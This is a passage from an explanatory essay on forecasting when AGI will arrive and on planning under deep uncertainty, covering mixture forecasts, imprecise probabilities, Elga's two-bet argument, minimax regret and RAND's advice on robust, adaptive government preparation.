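The middle row is also where faster AI research matters most. If Anthropic's models really are doubling the pace of progress, they could help find the missing innovation, and 5% a year would be too low even if present methods fall short of AGI by themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger skepticism, which holds that present systems couldn't help in this way because they can't make the conceptual leap to the design that would replace them. People who hold that view belong in the bottom row. METR's study gives them little reason to change their forecast, since it found that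 AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone.

Splitting a forecast into more cases is worthwhile only if it would change a date that somebody will act on, or if some observation could tell the new cases apart.

### What a usable forecast states

Here is an invented forecast, made in December 2026, that gives a reader enough to use it and to check it later.

- AGI means AI on general sale that does at least 90% of the remote work of 2026 as well as skilled professionals, at no greater cost.
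- The dates assume that no government limits training and no war stops chip production. That assumption has an 80% chance of holding until 2036.
- On that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 25% in 2030, 50% around the end of 2036 and 75% in 2060. There is a 12% chance that it comes after 2100 or never.
- The weights and yearly chances are the ones in the three-case table.
- These dates include a 10% chance that the three cases are the wrong ones. If so, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years.
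- If an AI held an office job for six months and improved as a good employee does, the weight on present methods would rise from 40% to 73%. Three more years of growth in compute with no progress on learning at work would lower it to 25%.

The conditions of a forecast can matter as much as its dates. If a war or a government limit can only delay AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is between 40% and 50% without the assumption. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts under different policies. They think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether anything they do would change it.

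Several dates are better than one for the reasons the mixture makes plain. For people with room for only a sentence, Adamczewski recommends two points on the curve rather than the median year. For a mixture, the weights should go in as well. A reader who finds 40% too high for present methods can then put in 20% and get a new forecast, instead of throwing the whole thing out. (A forecaster who can't defend a single weight can give a range.)

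Forecasters leave out the allowance for model error more often than any other part. Cotra in 2020 and Halstead this summer both made one, but only for AI arriving later than their models implied. The big mistake in Cotra's model made her date too late, so an allowance should widen the forecast in both directions. Sarma and colleagues raise the deeper possibility that AI researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, a conceptual breakthrough might replace the sufficiency question with a better one, which no weighting of today's cases would cover.

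Observations are most useful when the forecaster states how strongly each one counts as evidence. In the invented forecast, the successful office job is four times as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't. Seeing it therefore multiplies the odds by four, from 0.67 to 2.67, which gives the 73%. The lack of progress is half as likely if present methods suffice, so it halves the odds. Writing these ratios down in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

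Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs that cost more than $10 billion produce gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, to reasoning about causes and to long problems with many steps. Higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't do much to show which side is right, since both sides expect them. They also say that people with late dates should reconsider if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Those two results would be stronger evidence about the speed of research than about whether AI can learn an ordinary job, so they should change the yearly chances more than the weights.

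Even Deutsch has accepted a test for general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes an event on September 24, 2025, where Sam Altman asked about a future model that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. According to The Decoder, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence if the model could also explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the answer. The famous theorems that AI proved in 2026 don't meet this condition, because mathematicians had picked those problems long before.

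## Planning when experts cannot agree on the probabilities

A forecaster who splits a forecast into cases still has to decide how likely each case is, and the evidence on present methods doesn't settle that. One informed person might put the chance that present methods are enough to build general AI at 30% and another at 70%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Governments and companies still have to make plans. Some researchers think they should plan with the whole range of probabilities that the evidence allows, while others think that anyone who has to act needs a single probability.

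### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances. A fire insurer can't say whose house will burn down this year but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. AGI's arrival is uncertain in this sense because it can happen only once, though Davidson's reference classes are an attempt to find a group for it.

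Knight wrote that for a single isolated case there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". People form an opinion about the odds and treat it like any other probability. Yet he is often cited as the founder of the view that unmeasurable uncertainty calls for a different way of deciding. He did add that sensible people rarely treat a case as isolated, because gains and losses partly cancel out over a lifetime of decisions. His exception was a decision on which someone's whole fortune or life depends, and some people would put AGI in that class.

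In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in which the difference does seem to affect how people act. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability explains both preferences. The first implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Either these people are making a mistake, or a 50% chance based on counting balls differs from one based on knowing nothing.

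The term "deep uncertainty" comes from long-range planning. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply it when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- the right model of how the main forces affect each other
- the probabilities to put into the model
- how to value the possible outcomes

The timing of AGI meets all three conditions. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI labor can make up for scarce chips, which is a dispute about the model. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the typical AI safety leader give dates more than 20 years apart. People also disagree about whether regulating too late would be worse than regulating too early.

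However, the definition is easy to meet, since one dissenter is enough to prevent agreement. Some forecasts about AI are also much better supported than others. The ranges that AI Digest's readers gave for 2025 contained the actual result about as often as they should have, so forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are fairly close to Knight's "risk". Forecasts of when AI will learn an ordinary job have no such track record.

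### A range in place of a number

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities, used where no single figure can be justified. The usual reason for using one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is that ordinary probability theory seems to credit people with much more definite opinions than their evidence warrants. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence", a claim that Elga (2010) quotes and argues against in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. On Joyce's view, if the evidence is unspecific, even a cleverer forecaster with a faster computer would have no good reason to choose 50% over 45%.

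In the two-case forecast with yearly chances of 20% and 2%, suppose the weight p on present methods may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The chance of AGI within four years is then

0.59p + 0.08(1 − p)

which runs from 23% to 44%. The yearly chances are open to doubt too. If the 20% could be anything from 10% to 25%, the range widens to between 16% and 50%.

A forecaster can update a range by applying Bayes' rule to every value in it. Five years without AGI would move the range for p from 0.3–0.7 down to about 0.13–0.46. But a range of 0 to 1 would never move, because this kind of evidence can't shift a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Forecasters who prefer ranges therefore still have to commit to some limits at the start, or they can't learn anything from later evidence.

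### Which preparations are worth buying

Suppose a government will lose 100 units if AGI arrives within four years and the government has not prepared. Preparing prevents the whole loss. Without preparation, the expected loss is between 23 and 44 units, depending on p, the probability that AGI arrives in that time.

If preparation costs 10, it is worth buying at every point in the range. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. p would have to fall below about 4%, so even most skeptics about present methods should agree to buy it. If preparation costs 30, it is worth buying only when the chance of AGI within four years is above 30%, which requires p to be above 43%. People at opposite ends of the range will disagree about whether to buy it at that price, even if their arithmetic is correct.

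The cheap preparation is a robust choice, meaning it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert and colleagues contrast this with an optimal choice, which is best if a particular forecast is right but may be bad otherwise. At a January 2026 meeting on AGI and national security, lawmakers and experts discussed warning signs and a similar idea, "no-regrets" actions for the US government (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The term "no-regrets" is a little too optimistic, since a government that pays for the cheap preparation and sees no AGI will have wasted at least part of the money.

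Regret has an exact meaning in this field. It is the difference between how well a choice turned out and how well the best available choice would have turned out in the same future. For the preparation that costs 30, the regrets are:

| | AGI within four years | No AGI within four years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Do not prepare | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The minimax regret rule, discussed by the statistician L. J. Savage, is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means preparing. The rule is appealing because it needs no probabilities, but that is also its main fault, since it would still recommend preparing if the chance of AGI were one in a thousand. Lempert and colleagues mention this oversensitivity to unlikely disasters, and add that in a group the rule gives an opinion the same influence whether one person holds it or a hundred do.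 Participants can also manipulate the result by lying about their views.

Using the range from 23% to 44% can correct the oversensitivity. At the low end, preparing costs about 7 more on average than not preparing, and at the high end, not preparing costs about 14 more. Preparing has the smaller worst case, so the rule still favors it, but would now reject any preparation costing more than about 33, the middle of the range. With only two options, this version of minimax regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint as a single probability, so it's hard to see what the range adds to the final choice.

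The same example shows when a better forecast is worth paying for. Suppose the government starts from p = 0.5, and a study would move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. For the preparation costing 10, the study is worth nothing, because the government would buy either way. For the one costing 30, the government would cancel the purchase if the study gave 0.3, saving about 7 on average. That happens half the time, so the study is worth about 3.4. A study that settled whether present methods suffice would be worth about 11. These figures assume that the results arrive before preparation has to begin.

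### The case for one number

Many people find ranges evasive because every decision implies something like a number. A government that declines to spend 30 to prevent a loss of 100 is behaving as if the chance were below 30%, whatever its official forecast. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability by betting behavior. By his definition, someone who will pay up to $35 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives within four years assigns that outcome a probability of 35%.

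A defender of ranges can answer that people often have different prices for buying and selling. Someone whose range is 23% to 44% might buy the ticket below $23, sell it above $44, and do neither in between. A forced choice also doesn't have to express a belief. A hiker at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but can go left without thinking it's more likely to be correct.

Scoring is a harder problem for ranges. If AGI arrives within four years, the low end of the range gets a Brier score of 0.59 and the high end gets 0.32, and the forecast doesn't determine which score counts. Someone who answered "0% to 100%" could never be wrong. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use an earlier mathematical result to argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that no scoring rule can reward honesty about imprecise probabilities the way the Brier score rewards honesty about precise ones. This is a particular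 problem for Joyce, who also holds that beliefs are rational because of how close they come to the truth.

The difficulty arises only with ranges of probabilities, not ranges of dates. "An 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2060" gives a precise probability to a range of years, so anyone can score it once AGI arrives or 2060 passes.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no good rule for acting on them. He imagines someone who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The example works for the claim that present methods are enough to build general AI, if a trustworthy judge could settle it.

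- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so turning down both is a mistake. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one, because Bet A is attractive at any probability below 60% and Bet B at any probability above 40%.

For someone whose range is 30% to 70%, Bet A has a positive expected result at some probabilities and a negative one at others, so either accepting or refusing it seems reasonable. The same is true of Bet B. The person may then refuse both bets and give up a certain $5. A cautious rule that judges each bet by its worst expected result in the range is even worse, because it requires the person to refuse both, since each bet alone has a worst expected result of −$2.50.

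Elga considers several ways to avoid this mistake. Betting at the midpoint of the range works, but if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 50%, it's odd that it should support betting at exactly 50%. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A should narrow the person's range to 60% and above, so that Bet B becomes attractive. Elga objects that refusing a bet provides no evidence about the claim, just as choosing a raincoat provides no evidence that it will rain.

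The most natural proposal is that a person who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she faces it alone or after refusing Bet A. Elga therefore thinks that if she may rationally refuse it when it comes alone, she may also refuse it after refusing Bet A. He makes a similar objection to a rule under which the pair of refusals is irrational but neither refusal is irrational by itself.

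Governments can make the same mistake without placing any bets. An agency might decline to hire AI evaluators because AGI could be decades away, and later decline to fund a 20-year training program because AGI could arrive before the first students finish. Each refusal relies on a different end of the range, and together they could leave the agency worse off than if it had funded both, no matter when AGI arrives.

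### Where the dispute stands

Some defenders of ranges accept the result. According to Elga, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a rational person has no duty to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, instead argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that without them a person with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions. For example, Sally could compare whole plans before the first bet and rule out refusing both bets, because that is worse than accepting both. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, starts from the older complaint that single probabilities handle agnosticism badly. Having no opinion about a claim is different from having good evidence that its chance is 50%.

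Philosophers have not settled this question. In July 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorsed Elga's conclusion, and commenters soon debated the Sally example again. The dispute over plans depends on whether a past choice can give someone a reason to act when it no longer affects what they will get. Elga thinks it can't, but many people who keep to their plans would disagree.

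For AGI, the two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Elga's argument is strong against an agency that makes decisions one at a time and uses whichever end of the range suits it, but it doesn't show which number is right. An agency can use the range to learn which decisions depend on p, then either choose one value for all of them or judge them as a package. It should still publish the range, because a single figure would hide how much of the plan rests on judgment. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that basing policy advice on predictions under such conditions can undermine trust as well as lead to bad decisions.

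### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply the idea of robust choice to AGI in their review for RAND. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues advise preparing for an early arrival of AGI the same way. They also ask for conditional forecasts, one for each policy a government might choose, and for triggers that would make the government reassess its plans.

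Planners can separate policies that depend on when AGI arrives from those that don't. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI may come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't.

This is sensible, but a preparation can be useful in every scenario and still cost too much. Sarma and colleagues don't estimate what the items on their list would cost. They do describe costs that are easy to miss, such as when regulation favors big companies over start-ups or deters research. If a preparation appears to cost 10 but such costs bring the total to 30, it is no longer robust. They also point out that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

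Language models wrote most of the review's text, with people directing, checking and revising it. Its main figures from the AI Impacts surveys are correct. But besides mixing up two definitions of high-level machine intelligence, the review contains several other errors and doubtful claims:

- It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, without mentioning the misread spreadsheet column behind it.
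- It cites an "independent European policy assessment" as further support for AGI between 2030 and 2040. That assessment is *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which RAND itself published.
- It says that Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2027 to about 2030, though his median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.
- One chapter reports a score of about 85% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, while a table in the next chapter puts the best models "well below expert level" on it.
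- It says that the range of estimates has narrowed, but credible dates still run from 2027 to the second half of the century.

People make such mistakes too, so the errors don't show that using language models was a bad idea. Most of the advice doesn't depend on the errors, but they matter more for the review's claim that several independent methods agree on earlier dates, since one of its supposedly independent sources came from the same publisher.

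### When there is no time to adapt

Much of the advice depends on watching events and responding. Lempert and colleagues also favor adaptive strategies, which change as new information arrives, though they warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. Sarma and colleagues admit a more basic problem, which is that under the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they describe may not be ready and there may be too little time to learn from events.

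Suppose the government in the earlier example can also spend 5 now on monitoring and groundwork, and another 30 to finish preparing if it gets a warning in time. If AGI arrives without a usable warning, the government loses the full 100. The table leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting more expensive.

| Expected cost | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 23 | 33 | 44 |
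| Prepare fully now, for 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, with a 90% chance of a usable warning | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance | 20 | 27 | 33 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance | 25 | 34 | 43 |

Waiting is the best option across the whole range when a usable warning is very likely, but nowhere in the range when the chance of one is 20%. At p = 0.7, waiting beats preparing now only if the chance of a usable warning is above 61%. People who think AGI is close should be the most doubtful about waiting, because a fast arrival leaves the least time between the warning and the event.

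A warning also has to reach the people who need it in time for them to act. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hold the best data on one of their triggers, the share of AI research done by AI, and Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of the public report. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, a government that took METR's November report as its warning would have about a year to prepare. But Sarma and colleagues say that improving unemployment insurance and retraining capacity takes years of legislative and administrative work.

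They nevertheless advise against using their indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. It's also hard to specify a threshold in advance or to know which response will suit the circumstances. These are good reasons not to commit to something drastic on the basis of one benchmark. But the history could equally support deciding some responses beforehand, since governments that had made no commitments did little as AI passed each threshold.

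To prepare for the shortest timelines, a government could pass the slow parts of its response into law now but leave them inactive until they are needed. It could set up an unemployment scheme whose extra payments begin when job losses reach a stated level, or give a safety agency emergency powers that expire after 90 days unless legislators renew them. This costs more than planning to meet when the warning comes, and some of the preparation will be wasted if AGI is decades away. Legislators could still reverse a response that turns out to be a mistake.
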